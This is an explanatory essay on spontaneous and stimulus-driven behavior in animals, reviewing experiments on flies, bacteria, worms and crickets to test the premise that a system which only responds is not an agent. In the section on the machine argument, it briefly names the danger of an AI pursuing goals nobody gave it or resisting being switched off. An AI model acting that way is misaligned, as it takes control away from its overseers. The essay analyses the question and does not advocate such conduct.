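# Spontaneous and Stimulus-Driven Behavior in Animals, and What It Implies for Machine Initiative

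## What spontaneous behavior is, and why it matters to the question of machine agency

Spontaneous behavior is behavior that begins or changes without an identifiable stimulus triggering it at that moment. A resting animal gets up and walks, or a swimming one turns, and a close observer can find nothing in its surroundings that set off the movement. In stimulus-driven behavior, a particular preceding stimulus explains when the behavior starts and what form it takes, as when a puff of air causes a blink. Biologists have argued for more than a century over how much animal behavior is of each kind. The question now also bears on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because one argument that some AI systems are safe rests on the idea that a thing that only reacts is not an agent. An agent is the source of goal-directed actions, but definitions differ on whether it must also start some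 of them unprompted.

The same animal can make the same movement spontaneously or in response to a stimulus. *Hydra*, a freshwater relative of the jellyfish, is a small tube with tentacles at one end and a net of neurons instead of a brain. In *Multiple neuronal networks coordinate Hydra mechanosensory behavior*, Badhiwala, Primack and colleagues (2021) used a tiny air-driven valve to press on the middle of the animal's body for one second in every 31. They detected contractions by watching neurons near the foot, which flash with calcium activity each time the animal contracts. At the highest pressure, *Hydra* contracted within a second of the press 77 percent of the time. Without presses, it still contracted about every 73 seconds in the same apparatus. The neural activity differed between the two conditions. Without presses, it came mostly in bursts, and only 17 percent of contractions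 consisted of a single pulse, compared with more than 60 percent with the strongest presses.

Contractions occurred in 11 percent of randomly chosen seconds without a press. Some of the contractions that followed a press would therefore have happened anyway, and nobody can say that the press caused any particular one. The labels rest on a comparison of rates, which are fairly rough because each condition had only three animals. The millimeter-long worm *C. elegans* shows a similar contrast. It crawls backward both when someone taps its dish and when nobody does, but in *Co-transmission of neuropeptides and monoamines choreograph the C. elegans escape response*, only the tapped worms crawled forward faster afterwards than before.

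### The view that behavior is response

The idea that an outside event triggers every movement goes back to René Descartes in the seventeenth century. Before him, according to the American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1931), people usually supposed that an animal moved because something like a soul moved it. Descartes treated the body as a store of energy and looked for small outside forces that released that energy. He could demonstrate very little of this. Skinner judged the principle of the stimulus "little more than a guess" at the time, though it gave physiologists something to look for.

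By 1890 William James could describe the whole nervous organism as "a machine for converting stimuli into reactions". In *The brain as a dynamically active organ*, the neurobiologist Björn Brembs groups this remark with the English physiologist Charles Sherrington's proposal that a series of interacting reflexes keeps an animal walking. He also includes the later school of "reflexology", which tried to explain all behavior, including human behavior, as chains or webs of reflexes. John B. Watson, who founded behaviorism with a manifesto in 1913, said psychology should aim to predict the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response.

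The physiologist Jacques Loeb applied the idea to very simple animals, including a small jellyfish, *Tiaropsis indicans*, which bends its mouth-stalk to the exact spot where an experimenter has pricked its bell. Loeb proposed that the jellyfish does this without searching for the spot. A prick raises muscle tension on all sides, but most strongly nearby, so the stalk is pulled toward the prick. A cut in the bell between the stalk and the pricked spot would interrupt some of the lines of pull, so the stalk should bend in roughly the right direction but miss the exact spot.

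### The dissenters

George Romanes had made such cuts well before Loeb wrote, and his 1885 account of them does not fit Loeb's explanation. The American zoologist H. S. Jennings (1906), in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*, pointed out that the stalk of a cut animal moved from one part of the bell to another, sometimes to the point opposite the prick, rather than simply leaning in the right direction. It kept moving for as long as the pricking continued. Jennings concluded that each miss changed something inside the animal. The prick explains why the movement began but not the form it took, so the case meets only half of the definition of stimulus-driven behavior.

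Jennings's larger claim was that activity needs no present stimulus. *Vorticella*, a single-celled organism shaped like a bell on a stalk, feeds for a while by beating its cilia (tiny hairs), then contracts and folds up, then opens again. It repeats this at fairly regular intervals even in uniform conditions. Jennings reasoned that the organism must have changed, since its surroundings had not. It stores energy from its food and releases that energy by moving, so an observer need not assume that something outside is making it move. He also found that *Stentor*, another single-celled organism, changes its reaction to a constant stimulus. Under a steady stream of carmine grains, the same individual at first did nothing, then bent to a new position, then reversed its cilia, then contracted repeatedly, and finally broke loose and swam away.

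A defender of the reflex view can reply that the organism's internal state is part of the machinery, and that the same state and the same stimulus always give the same reaction. Jennings was willing to accept this formula, but he recognized that it applies to dogs and people exactly as it applies to *Stentor*. He also recognized that scientists assume it before they make their observations, so no observation could count against it.

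*Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) describes an experiment in which Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt let hoverflies walk inside a drum painted with vertical stripes. When the drum turned, the flies turned with it. When the drum stood still and a fly turned by itself, the stripes swept across its eyes in much the same way, yet it made no correction. To test whether flies shut out vision while they walk, von Holst and Mittelstaedt glued the flies' heads on upside down, which swapped the left and right eyes. These flies ran in uncontrollable circles as soon as they walked in the stationary drum, so they did see the stripes. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that a fly expects the visual motion its own turn will cause and corrects only for motion it did not expect. The same stimulus therefore has different effects depending on whether the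 animal's own movement produced it. The experiment does not show what made the fly walk in the first place, since a fly startled into walking would need to make the same comparison.

In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2016), Skinner distinguished respondent behavior, which a stimulus elicits, from operant behavior, which the organism emits. Closing the eyelid in response to a cinder in the eye is respondent. Behavior is operant if, on the occasions when it occurs, "no correlated stimulus can be detected", though a stimulus that can elicit the same movement may well exist. Without a stimulus to measure from, an operant has no threshold and no latency (the delay between stimulus and response), so Skinner measured its strength by how often it occurred. Biologists still measure spontaneous behavior this way. *A C. elegans neuron both promotes and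 suppresses motor behavior* reports that the worm reverses about twice a minute. The overall rate is stable, although nobody can predict the next reversal.

Skinner also described a relation between stimulus and behavior that falls under neither heading. If pressing a lever brings a rat food only while a light is on, the rat comes to press mostly when the light is on. In Skinner's phrase, the light sets the occasion for the response, but it does not force the press as the cinder forces the blink.

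Skinner thought that much of the search for eliciting stimuli came from a fear of "spontaneity", with its suggestion of freedom. He did not share the fear, because he believed that emitted behavior had causes, though he wrote that its originating forces were "not located in the environment". Much later, in a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, he compared the emission of behavior to a hot filament emitting light that was never in it, and preferred to say that an operant simply occurs.

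### Three meanings of one word

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "spontaneous," which covers three separate claims. The first is that a behavior started without a trigger. Put positively, processes inside the system started it rather than a cue, which is called self-initiation. The second is behavioral variability, meaning that the system does different things when its surroundings are the same. The third is that nothing in the past, inside or outside the system, determined what it would do.

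Writers easily shift from one meaning of "spontaneous" to another. Brembs defines an action as behavior for which it is impossible to find an eliciting stimulus, or whose delay or size varies so widely that the term "response" becomes useless. This definition includes behavior that plainly has a trigger, as long as it varies enough. Later in the same article, he writes that most scholars regard "freedom from the chains of causality" as a prerequisite of free will, which is a different condition from either of the two in his definition.

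A doorbell can illustrate the difference between behavior that has no trigger, behavior that varies, and behavior that is not determined in advance. If a clock rings the bell every hour, the rings have no outside trigger, but they are all alike and the clockwork determines them. If the bell instead has a drum of twelve tunes that moves to the next tune at each press, every ring has a trigger and the same press brings a different tune each time, but anyone who knows the drum's position can predict the tune. In a third version, a press sounds the usual chime unless a particular radioactive atom decays at that instant. If that never happens in ten thousand presses, every ring has had a trigger and sounded the same. But if physicists are right that nothing determines in advance when an atom will decay, then nothing determined in advance that the bell would ring.

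*Vorticella*, which contracts regularly, resembles the clock. The worm's reaction to touch is more like the drum of tunes. *Flexible motor sequence generation during stereotyped escape responses* used light of a fixed intensity and duration to switch on the worm's touch neurons. The worms backed up in about nine trials out of ten. Some then made a deep turn and left in a new direction, while others went on much as before. The atom has no counterpart in the animal experiments, because no record of behavior can show that a movement lacked a determining cause. A fully determined system can also be unpredictable if it magnifies differences too small to measure. Brembs believes that physics has ruled out determinism, but he grants that nobody knows whether the small disturbances that brains amplify are quantum chance or ordinary thermal noise. Behavior that is spontaneous in the sense of having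 no identifiable trigger involves only the first of the three claims, and it may be as thoroughly caused as anything else.

None of the three bells has a goal, since none rings louder or plays another tune if nobody comes to the door. Pursuing a goal means something like persisting, and changing what one does, until a certain result occurs, and a stimulus can start that process. Jennings described how the large sea anemone *Stoichactis* clears sand or dead plankton from its disk. The tentacles under the debris collapse and leave a smooth surface, from which moving water may wash it away. If the debris stays, the disk swells up behind it or the nearest edge sinks, so that it slides off. If a rock blocks that edge, the anemone slowly rolls the debris across to the other side, which can take half an hour. All of this is a reaction to the debris, but it looks much more like the pursuit of a goal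 than the unprompted contraction of *Vorticella* does.

### The argument about machines

A language model is a program that computes an output, usually text, from the input it receives. Between calls it does nothing. An episode is one stretch of a machine's activity, from the input that starts it to the point where it stops, and in the simplest arrangement a person's request opens every episode. Advocates of tool AI, meaning AI systems whose purpose is to answer or compute on request and not to pursue goals of their own, can build an argument on this fact:

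1. An agent starts at least some of its actions itself.
2. A model that runs only when someone calls it starts nothing itself; it only responds.
3. Therefore such a model is not an agent.
4. Some dangers come only from agents, for example the danger that a system works toward goals nobody gave it, or resists people who try to switch it off.
5. Therefore those dangers do not come from such a model.

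Brembs states the first premise almost word for word: "Agency is assigned to entities who initiate actions themselves." He was writing about animals and people and drew no conclusion about machines.

Animal evidence can bear on this first premise. Animals, including people, are the clearest agents we know of, so it matters whether they start things unprompted, and whether an animal that has lost this ability still pursues goals when prompted. These facts cannot settle the premise alone, because a philosopher may define agency as requiring self-initiation, but would then have to explain why that requirement matters. Premise 2 is about machines, so only observing machines can test it, although animal research helps clarify what would count as starting something. Animal research has little to offer on premise 4.

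The methods differ mostly in how they deal with stimuli that nobody noticed. Skinner called merely asserting that there must be a stimulus "an unsatisfactory appeal to ignorance", but a researcher who says that there was none is also arguing from a failure to find one. One remedy is to hold the surroundings constant and record what the animal does, as experimenters have done with tethered flies. They can do this in open loop, where the animal's movements do not change what it senses, whereas in a closed loop each movement changes what the animal senses and so may trigger the next.

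But even a tethered fly senses its own body, so physiologists have gone further and cut nervous systems off from the senses. They found central pattern generators, neural circuits that produce rhythmic movement commands without rhythmic sensory input. Other researchers record readiness activity, the neural activity that builds up before a self-initiated movement, which is called the readiness potential in human scalp recordings. Certain brain injuries and insect venoms take away initiative but leave responding largely intact, and these cases are the closest we have to a direct test of whether an agent can do without self-initiation. Theorists and field biologists ask what an animal gains when an opponent cannot predict it, or when it tries things out with no cue to guide it. The closest equivalent to these experiments for a machine is to leave it running without a task and record what it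 does.

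## Behavior recorded while the surroundings are held constant

If an animal's behavior changes while an experimenter tries to hold its surroundings constant, the change must come either from inside the animal or from an input the experimenter failed to control. The design alone cannot distinguish between the two. Removing possible stimuli one by one makes a hidden stimulus less likely, and the timing of the behavior may give further clues. The best-known experiment of this kind used tethered fruit flies, because an experimenter can control almost everything they see.

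### Fruit flies in a blank drum

A fruit fly in free flight travels fairly straight and changes course in sudden turns of up to 90 degrees, each lasting about a twentieth of a second. An observer cannot tell whether something the fly saw triggered a given turn. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) therefore removed visual cues. They glued each fly by its head and thorax to a small copper hook and hung it from a torque meter, which measures how hard a fly is trying to turn left or right. The fly could beat its wings but could not turn. Each attempted turn appeared as a short spike of torque, and they mainly analyzed the intervals between spikes.

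There were three groups of 13 flies, and each fly flew for 30 minutes. One group flew inside a blank, evenly lit white drum, 58 millimeters across. The drum stood still whatever the fly did, so the visual loop was open. The other two groups flew in a closed loop, in which a motor let the fly steer by rotating the drum against its torque. One of these groups saw a single black stripe, which fruit flies tend to turn toward, and the other saw an even pattern of dashes, which gave the fly no direction to prefer. Maye and colleagues excluded interrupted flights and flies with fewer than 300 spikes, so the results describe persistent fliers.

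The flies in the blank drum kept turning, and their torque varied across its whole range. *Wings of Change*, a later study that also used a torque meter, found spontaneous swings in torque at least as large as those a moving pattern evokes.

Maye and colleagues tested what they call the robot hypothesis, which is that a brain converts input to output by fixed rules and that any variation left when the input is constant is noise. If this is right, the timing of turns in the blank drum should look like noise, so they compared it with increasingly elaborate kinds of noise.

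### Comparing the timing with chance

The simplest kind is a Poisson process, in which the chance of a turn in the next instant is always the same, however long ago the last turn was. The intervals between turns then follow an exponential distribution. If a fly turns λ times per second on average, the probability that an interval lasts longer than *t* seconds is e^(−λt). Fewer than one in a hundred intervals should exceed five times the average.

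Maye and colleagues fitted a Poisson process to each fly from the blank drum and used it to generate a matching artificial series. They scored every series with a method for grading random-number generators, which treats successive intervals as the coordinates of points in space and compares an average over those points with the value expected by chance. All three groups of flies departed further from randomness than the artificial series did (H = 17.2, p < 0.0007 overall, and p < 0.03 for each group against the artificial series). The flies produced more long intervals than chance would predict.

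Statisticians call such an excess a heavy tail. In one common form, a power law, the number of intervals of length *l* is proportional to l^(−μ). If μ is 2, intervals twice as long are a quarter as common. When μ is between 1 and 3, it is the exponent of a Lévy distribution. The exponents for flies in the blank drum and in the dashed drum both fell within this range. The exponent for the dashed drum was close to 2, which in theory suits a search for scattered targets. But an artificial series from a Cox process, which is a Poisson process whose rate varies at random, also had an exponent in this range. The heavy tail therefore did not rule out noise, as Maye and colleagues acknowledge.

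Maye and colleagues next examined the order of the intervals. They treated each run of three successive intervals as a point in three-dimensional space, each run of four as a point in four-dimensional space, and so on. If the intervals come in random order, the points fill each space, and the measured dimension of the cloud keeps rising with the dimension of the space. If earlier intervals constrain later ones, the points stay within a smaller region and the measured dimension levels off. It leveled off for the flies but not for the Cox series. This difference was subtle, so they also shuffled each series 1,000 times and checked how often a shuffled version gave the original dimension. This was rare for the flies, with an average probability well below 0.05, but not for the Cox series. Each group of flies differed from the Cox series on this test (p < 0.02).

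The order of the flies' intervals therefore mattered. The Cox series had no order for shuffling to destroy, because the program that made it drew a new rate for every interval. But the result doesn't rule out a rate that drifts slowly at random, perhaps because the fly is tiring, since that would also produce intervals whose order mattered.

A further test measured how long the influence of earlier intervals lasts. The spread of the intervals' running total around its expected value grows as *n* to the power α, where *n* is the number of intervals. If successive intervals are unrelated, α is ½, so four times as many intervals give twice the spread. In all three groups of flies α differed from ½ (p < 0.001), which implies correlations over long stretches of the record. Maye and colleagues compared the flies with a chain of Poisson processes in which the events at each level set the rate at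 the next. With a linear link between levels, α did not differ reliably from ½. With a nonlinear link, α differed from ½ (p < 0.04), but by less than it did in the flies from the blank drum (p < 0.005).

Finally, they tried to forecast each record by using one half of it to predict the other. Their method, the S-map, bases each forecast on what followed similar stretches in the past. A setting called θ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get. At zero, all past stretches count equally and one linear rule covers the whole record, while at higher values the rule changes with the current situation. If forecasts improve as θ rises, the process is nonlinear, which means roughly that the same change has different effects in different states. Forecasts of the intervals improved slightly but consistently, though they remained poor. Forecasts of the raw torque were much better and improved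 more. The article's statistical methods cover the earlier measures but include no significance test for this one, although the main conclusion depends on it.

Maye and colleagues tested whether any brain would give this result simply because nerve cells are nonlinear. They adapted a simulated agent made of three nonlinear units. One unit activates the other two, which produce left and right turns and inhibit each other. When they adjusted the agent by hand until its torque looked like a fly's, the nonlinear signature was missing. When they pushed the units into an unstable range, the signature appeared, but the torque no longer looked like a fly's. They concluded that nonlinear parts are not enough and that the fly's circuits must also be unstable.

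The control is clever but provides little evidence. Maye and colleagues judged the likeness by eye. One three-part model failed to match the flies in both respects, but another model, including one driven by noise, might succeed.

### Noise, chaos and the "initiator"

Maye and colleagues attributed the flies' turns to an "initiator", meaning nonlinear, unstable brain processes that start behavior without a cue. They argued that evolution has tuned these processes to make the animal hard to predict.

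Such a process could be completely deterministic. One of the series Maye and colleagues used for comparison came from the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number *x* with 3.9 × *x* × (1 − *x*). Starting from 0.300 and from 0.301, the rule gives 0.951 and 0.953 after three steps, but 0.93 and 0.36 after 15. The rule involves no randomness, but anyone who knew the starting number to only two decimal places could not have predicted the result after 15 steps. Maye and colleagues accept that the processes behind the flies' turns may be of this kind, so when they call behavior "indeterminate" they mean that nobody could predict it exactly.

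The nonlinear signature also does not show that the turns lacked a trigger. Flies that steered by the black stripe had it too, and a stripe does elicit turns. Maye and colleagues took this as reassurance that the signature was not an artifact of the blank drum. But a signature that appears with and without an eliciting stimulus cannot be used to identify self-initiated behavior.

A fly's torque record does not show which part of the fly initiates the behavior. Torque depends on the brain, nerve cord, wing muscles and the sense organs on the body, and a nonlinear process in any of these could affect the record. In fruit-fly larvae, at least, searching movements continue even after experimenters silence the brain.

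The evidence for a Lévy distribution is weaker than the evidence that order matters. Maye and colleagues pooled the intervals from all the flies in each group and fitted one straight line, which doesn't show how much the exponent varied from fly to fly. Pooling can also produce a heavy tail by itself. If some flies tend to have shorter intervals than others, the mixture may look like a power law even if each fly's intervals are exponential. Similar claims about other animals have been challenged. In 2007 Andrew Edwards and colleagues reexamined a well-known power law in the flights of wandering albatrosses and found that the longest "flights" were probably periods when the birds were on land. The comparison with a Poisson process and the shuffling test avoid the pooling problem, because Maye and colleagues calculated those measures separately for each fly.

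In *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023) later reanalyzed the fly recordings in terms of algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. A short program can produce a thousand left turns in a row, whereas a patternless sequence needs a program about as long as itself. No method can calculate this length exactly in every case, so Zenil and colleagues estimated it by running a huge number of small programs and counting how often each short sequence came out. Sequences that short programs can produce come out more often. For longer sequences, they broke the sequence into blocks and combined the estimates.

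The left-right sequences from the blank drum were the furthest from random. They also scored highest on an estimate of logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces the sequence. Zenil and colleagues took this to mean that flies without stimuli work harder to find a useful way of flying. A simpler explanation may be that a fly in a blank drum has no landmark to steer by, so its torque drifts and stays on one side for long stretches, which would make the sequence easier to compress. The reanalysis uses the earlier recordings, so it is not a replication. Its figure lists 6, 18 and 13 flies in the three groups, which does not match the original 13 in each.

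### How much of free flight is spontaneous

A tethered fly in a white drum is in a very unusual situation. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) tracked 88 flies flying freely in an arena two meters across with a checkered wall. They recorded 6,613 turns and calculated how often flies turned left and right at each combination of heading and distance from the wall. They looked for a single number, computed from the fly's position, that would predict both rates. One such number worked for 93 percent of these combinations. The exceptions were those in which the fly was heading straight at a nearby wall.

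Flies turned about 4 times per second where the visual stimulus was strongest and about 0.4 times per second where it had no effect. Censi and colleagues concluded that roughly 90 percent of turns in the most stimulating places were responses to what the fly saw, and that comparatively few turns in free flight are spontaneous. But the 90 percent applies only to those places. Across the whole arena, flies turned 1.37 times per second on average, so a constant baseline of 0.4 would account for roughly 30 percent of all turns. Predicting the rate of turning also doesn't make individual turns predictable. In the middle of the arena, the stimulus value correctly gave even odds of left and right, so it could not predict which way a fly would turn.

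The baseline fits the tethered experiments reasonably well. Censi and colleagues estimated that the rate of spontaneous turning in tethered flies could account for about three quarters of the baseline. Their record of behavior, like any other, could not show whether these turns came from pure chance or from an internal state that follows fixed rules.

### A bacterium in a uniform medium

The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which has no nervous system, swims in nearly straight runs separated by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells in three dimensions with a tracking microscope. Even in a uniform medium, the cells tumbled at irregular times. Runs lasted about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second, and run lengths were roughly exponentially distributed, as in a Poisson process. Runs became longer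 when a cell swam toward a higher concentration of an attractive chemical, but nobody could predict when the next tumble would come.

The cell runs when the motors that drive its flagella (the long filaments it swims with) turn counterclockwise, and tumbles when they turn clockwise. In *From molecular noise to behavioural variability in a single bacterium* (2004), Korobkova, Emonet and colleagues fixed cells to a microscope slide, attached a tiny bead to a flagellum and recorded which way the bead turned. The medium contained no attractant and did not support growth. They followed one motor for 170 minutes.

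The share of time that a motor spent turning clockwise drifted over periods of up to about 15 minutes. If a Poisson process governed the switching, that share would even out over any period much longer than a few seconds. The lengths of the counterclockwise intervals had a heavy-tailed distribution resembling a power law. When Korobkova and colleagues averaged the records of many cells, the slow drift disappeared, which explains why measurements on whole populations had missed it.

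Korobkova and colleagues then traced the slow variation to the signal that controls the motor. Receptors on the cell's surface control the amount of activated CheY, a signaling protein that makes the motor more likely to turn clockwise. The researchers gave mutant cells a permanently active form of CheY, so that the receptors no longer controlled the signal. Most of the slow variation vanished, and the intervals became exponentially distributed for both directions of rotation, so the motor itself was not the source. They also varied the amount of CheR, an enzyme that adjusts the receptors' sensitivity by attaching small chemical groups to them. The slow variation was weaker at about twice the normal amount of CheR and gone at four times.

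A cell contains few copies of the enzymes that adjust its receptors, so chance events involving single molecules can matter. *Noisy signaling in a bacterial network* (Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology, 2017) reports that Colin and co-workers later measured the activity of this signaling pathway in single cells from second to second. The activity fluctuated, but a strong dose of attractant, which shuts the pathway down, suppressed the fluctuations.

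This evidence is much stronger than that from flies, because Korobkova and colleagues changed a particular part of the cell and saw the variation disappear. It also weakens the argument for an initiator in the fly. Maye and colleagues treated noise as a sign that variability comes from outside the animal, and unstable nonlinearity as a sign that it comes from inside. In the bacterium, however, the noise arises inside the cell, and a nonlinear signaling network amplifies it. Heavy tails and long-lasting correlations can therefore come from molecular chance, without a dedicated mechanism for initiating behavior. Korobkova and colleagues suggested that evolution had nonetheless favored the variation, since slightly more CheR would have made the cells steadier.

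However, they measured motors on cells stuck to glass, and called it only "conceivable" that the runs of swimming cells would show the same pattern. Berg and Brown's exponential result does not rule this out, because their tracks were too short to show a drift that takes minutes.

In *E. coli*, at least, the same network produces both spontaneous variation in behavior and responses to chemicals. Park and colleagues (2010), in *Interdependence of behavioural variability*, found a fixed relation between how much a cell's behavior fluctuates without a stimulus and how it responds to a small one. A mutation that changed one would therefore tend to change the other.

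### The same stimulus, different responses

Experimenters can also hold the input constant by presenting the same stimulus repeatedly. The worm *C. elegans* reverses less often when it meets an attractive odor, but it does not respond every time. Its response varies even when the odor is a thousand times stronger than the weakest it can detect, so the variation is not due to a faint signal.

Gordus, Pokala and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback from Network States Generates Variability in a Probabilistic Olfactory Circuit*, looked for where in the worm's neural circuit the response to an odor becomes unreliable. They held worms in a tiny chamber, exposed them to an odor for one minute and recorded calcium, a sign of neural activity, in several kinds of neurons. The sensory neuron AWC responded promptly every time, but three kinds of neurons between AWC and the muscles (AIB, RIM and AVA) did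 not. Each flipped between a high and a low activity state, and in constant conditions a state could last from a few seconds to several minutes. The three usually flipped together. High activity in all of them went with crawling backward, and the odor tended to switch them all to low.

Whether the odor switched AIB off depended on the activity of all three neurons when it arrived. If only AIB's activity was high, the odor always switched it off quickly. If all three were high, AIB switched off after a variable delay or not at all. Gordus and colleagues then used a toxin to block the chemical signals that RIM sends to other neurons. With those signals blocked, more than 80 percent of the neurons switched off rapidly when the odor came. Blocking RIM's signals also made the behavior of freely moving worms more reliable.

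Gordus and colleagues had measured and changed part of the kind of internal state that Jennings could only infer. The variation looked random only to an observer who could not see the activity of AIB, RIM and AVA. But something must still determine when the three neurons flip in constant conditions. Gordus and colleagues left this open, writing that the mechanism could be "stochastic, chaotic, or simply complex."

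Brembs (2015), in *watching a paradigm shift in neuroscience*, takes the study as further evidence that nervous systems are always active and that stimuli merely modulate this activity. The neurons did switch between high and low without any odor, which supports his view. But in most trials the odor also drove them from high to low within seconds, which is a fairly ordinary response to a stimulus.

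The recordings are also limited because most came from restrained worms that had received a drug affecting nerve signals. *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that the reversal neurons of immobilized worms typically changed state three or four times in 12 minutes, whereas free worms reverse about twice a minute. Recordings from restrained animals may therefore show that spontaneous activity exists without showing how much of it there normally is.

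Tethered flies also vary their response to a single stimulus. Toepfer, Wolf and Heisenberg (2018), in *Multi-stability with ambiguous visual stimuli in Drosophila orientation behavior*, surrounded each fly with two overlapping patterns of dots, one drifting clockwise and the other counterclockwise. The fly could steer to hold either pattern still or to follow the average of the two motions. Flies kept switching among these three behaviors at irregular times, although nothing in the stimulus marked when to switch. The contrast of the patterns did affect how often each behavior occurred. At the lowest contrast, flies held one pattern or the other still about 60 percent of the time, but at the highest they followed the average 82 percent of the time.

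### Stimuli that nobody controlled

All of this assumes that the experimenters held the input constant. Maye and colleagues did not control the sounds their flies could hear, but they argued that any remaining changes in the surroundings were far smaller than the stimuli known to trigger turns, and random in a simple way that would not produce the order they found.

This argument fits poorly with their conclusion. An unstable system magnifies very small differences, so the stronger the case for instability, the less it matters that the leftover disturbances were small. A nonlinear brain could also convert simple random input into complicated output. Even so, a turn that a faint sound triggered in an unstable fly would not be stimulus-driven in the usual sense. If countless tiny disturbances could each have triggered it, the one that did explains very little about when the fly turned and nothing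 about why it turned left.

Stimuli that the animal produces itself are a more serious problem. A fly's eyes are fixed to its head, but small muscles move the retina inside each eye. *Muscles that move the retina augment compound-eye vision in Drosophila* describes tethered flies in front of a motionless striped pattern. The flies' retinas occasionally jumped, usually by less than one degree, and in darkness the jumps reached about five degrees. The image on the retina therefore changed although the scene did not. This matters less in a blank drum, where moving the retina barely changes the image.

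A fly in a blank drum still senses its own body, through organs on its wings and on its halteres, the small knobs behind the wings that help it balance. In *Proprioceptive feedback determines visuomotor gain in Drosophila*, tethered flies tried to turn away from a dark spot expanding to one side, and normal flies widened the wingbeat on that side by about 3.5 degrees. The change was about 1.5 degrees with less feedback from the halteres and about 6.5 degrees with less feedback from the wings. Signals from the body can therefore alter the size of a turn even when the fly cannot rotate. If they can also affect when the next turn begins, each turn in the blank drum would have changed the input for the next one. That could produce some of the order that Maye and colleagues found in the intervals, without an initiator.

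## Movement produced by nervous systems cut off from input

An experimenter can test whether an animal's own body is supplying the stimulus for a movement by cutting the nerves that carry sensation to the brain and spinal cord. If the movement continues, it did not need those signals. Physiologists used this method long before the experiments on flies in blank drums, to find out whether walking is a chain of reflexes in which the feel of each step triggers the next.

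### Stepping and flight without sensation

Sherrington thought that stepping depended on sensory signals from the legs. Thomas Graham Brown, who worked in Sherrington's laboratory in Liverpool, published evidence against this in 1911. Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Blue plaque review series*, describe his experiment on cats. Brown cut the roots through which sensory nerves from the hind legs enter the spinal cord. He disabled all the hind-leg muscles except two at one ankle, one that flexes it and one that extends it, and tied these to levers that traced their movements on a turning drum. Then he cut through the spinal cord just above the part that controls the hind legs.

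At first the ankle stayed mostly flexed. Then the two muscles contracted in turn, as they do in walking, and finally the ankle stayed extended. Brown wrote that this stepping "scarcely differs, if indeed it differs at all" from stepping with the sensory nerves intact. He concluded that the spinal cord produces the rhythm and that sensation adjusts the individual steps to the ground. He also saw stepping in animals anesthetized deeply enough to abolish their reflexes, according to *Preclinical evidence supporting the clinical development of central pattern generator-modulating therapies*.

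Most physiologists ignored Brown for half a century, until an experiment on desert locusts changed their minds. Donald Wilson began the experiment hoping to show that feedback from the wings was essential. A locust beats its wings about 17 times a second. Wilson (1961), in *The Central Nervous Control of Flight in a Locust*, found that the sensory nerves of the wings fire at particular points in each beat, which in principle gives reflexes enough information to time the whole beat. He then cut away more and more of the animal, in over forty preparations. The most extreme was just a head, the nerve cord of the thorax with its air supply, and a strip of cuticle.

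When Wilson blew air at the head, the nerves that would have driven the flight muscles still fired in rhythmic bursts. In preparations that kept stumps of these muscles, the wing-raising and wing-lowering muscles contracted alternately, most often about seven times a second. The rhythm was much slower than normal but kept its basic order. A steady wind has no rhythm, so it could not have supplied the timing. Wilson also gave the nerve cord a short burst of shocks twice a second, and between bursts the muscles went through four or five cycles of their own.

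### How two groups of neurons take turns

To explain the alternation, Brown proposed that the spinal cord contains two groups of neurons, called half-centers, one for the flexor muscles and one for the extensors. Each inhibits the other, and both receive steady excitation from elsewhere.

Suppose the flexor group happens to fire first. It contracts the flexors and silences the extensor group. The leg would stay bent if the flexor group kept firing at the same rate, but neurons that keep firing tire, so the group slows down and inhibits the extensor group less. Eventually the steady excitation outweighs the inhibition, and the extensor group begins to fire. It silences the flexor group, which recovers while the extensor group tires, so the two groups alternate even though their input is constant.

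Later researchers called this switch "release" and found a second one, "escape", which begins in the silenced neuron. In some neurons, inhibition slowly turns on a current that pushes the neuron back toward firing. When the current is strong enough, the neuron fires even though the neuron inhibiting it is still active. Both switches occur in the neurons that drive a leech's heartbeat.

Two neurons that inhibit each other can produce a rhythm even if neither is rhythmic by itself. Calabrese and Marder describe experiments on pairs of neurons from the nervous system of a crab's stomach. Each neuron was silent when isolated. A computer measured the voltage of both neurons and injected into each the current that an inhibitory connection from the other would have produced, along with an artificial version of the current that lets a neuron escape inhibition. The two neurons then fired in alternating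 bursts. In another experiment, a living leech neuron alternated in the same way with an electronic one.

### A rhythm is not a decision to start

Central pattern generators, the class of circuits that includes half-centers, explain how a movement repeats but not necessarily why it begins. Brown counted the cut through the spinal cord as the stimulus for his cats' stepping, and Wilson's locusts needed wind or electric shocks, so neither animal moved spontaneously by the definition used so far. Other pattern generators run all the time, like the one that drives the pylorus, part of a crab's stomach. These need no trigger, but neither does a heartbeat, so the lack of a trigger is not evidence of a decision.

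Naniwa and Aonuma (2021), in *Descending and Ascending Signals That Maintain Rhythmic Walking Pattern in Crickets*, separated the start of walking from its rhythm. They held crickets on a floating foam ball so the animals could walk in place. Intact crickets started walking on their own during a ten-minute recording. In five others, the researchers cut both nerve connections between the brain and the subesophageal ganglion, a cluster of neurons just below it. These crickets did not walk until someone touched the sensory appendages at the tail with a paintbrush. Then they walked with the normal gait, in which three legs swing while the other three push. Their middle legs were on average 193 degrees apart in the stepping cycle, compared with 165 degrees in intact crickets and 180 degrees for perfect alternation.

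The operation stopped unprompted walking and left the walking rhythm almost unchanged. But a cricket can apparently start walking without a brain if the signal comes from elsewhere in its body. The same laboratory had earlier found that headless crickets walked after defecating, and had traced the signal to the last ganglion of the abdomen. An observer who did not know about the signal might well have called the walk spontaneous.

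### Fruit-fly larvae with the brain and senses blocked

Fruit-fly larvae crawl forward by passing a wave of contraction along the body, and they pause and bend to change direction. *Optimal searching behaviour generated intrinsically by the central pattern generator for locomotion* (Sims, Humphries and colleagues, 2019) reports that larvae keep exploring even after a more drastic loss of input, when the brain and sense organs cannot influence the circuits that move the body.

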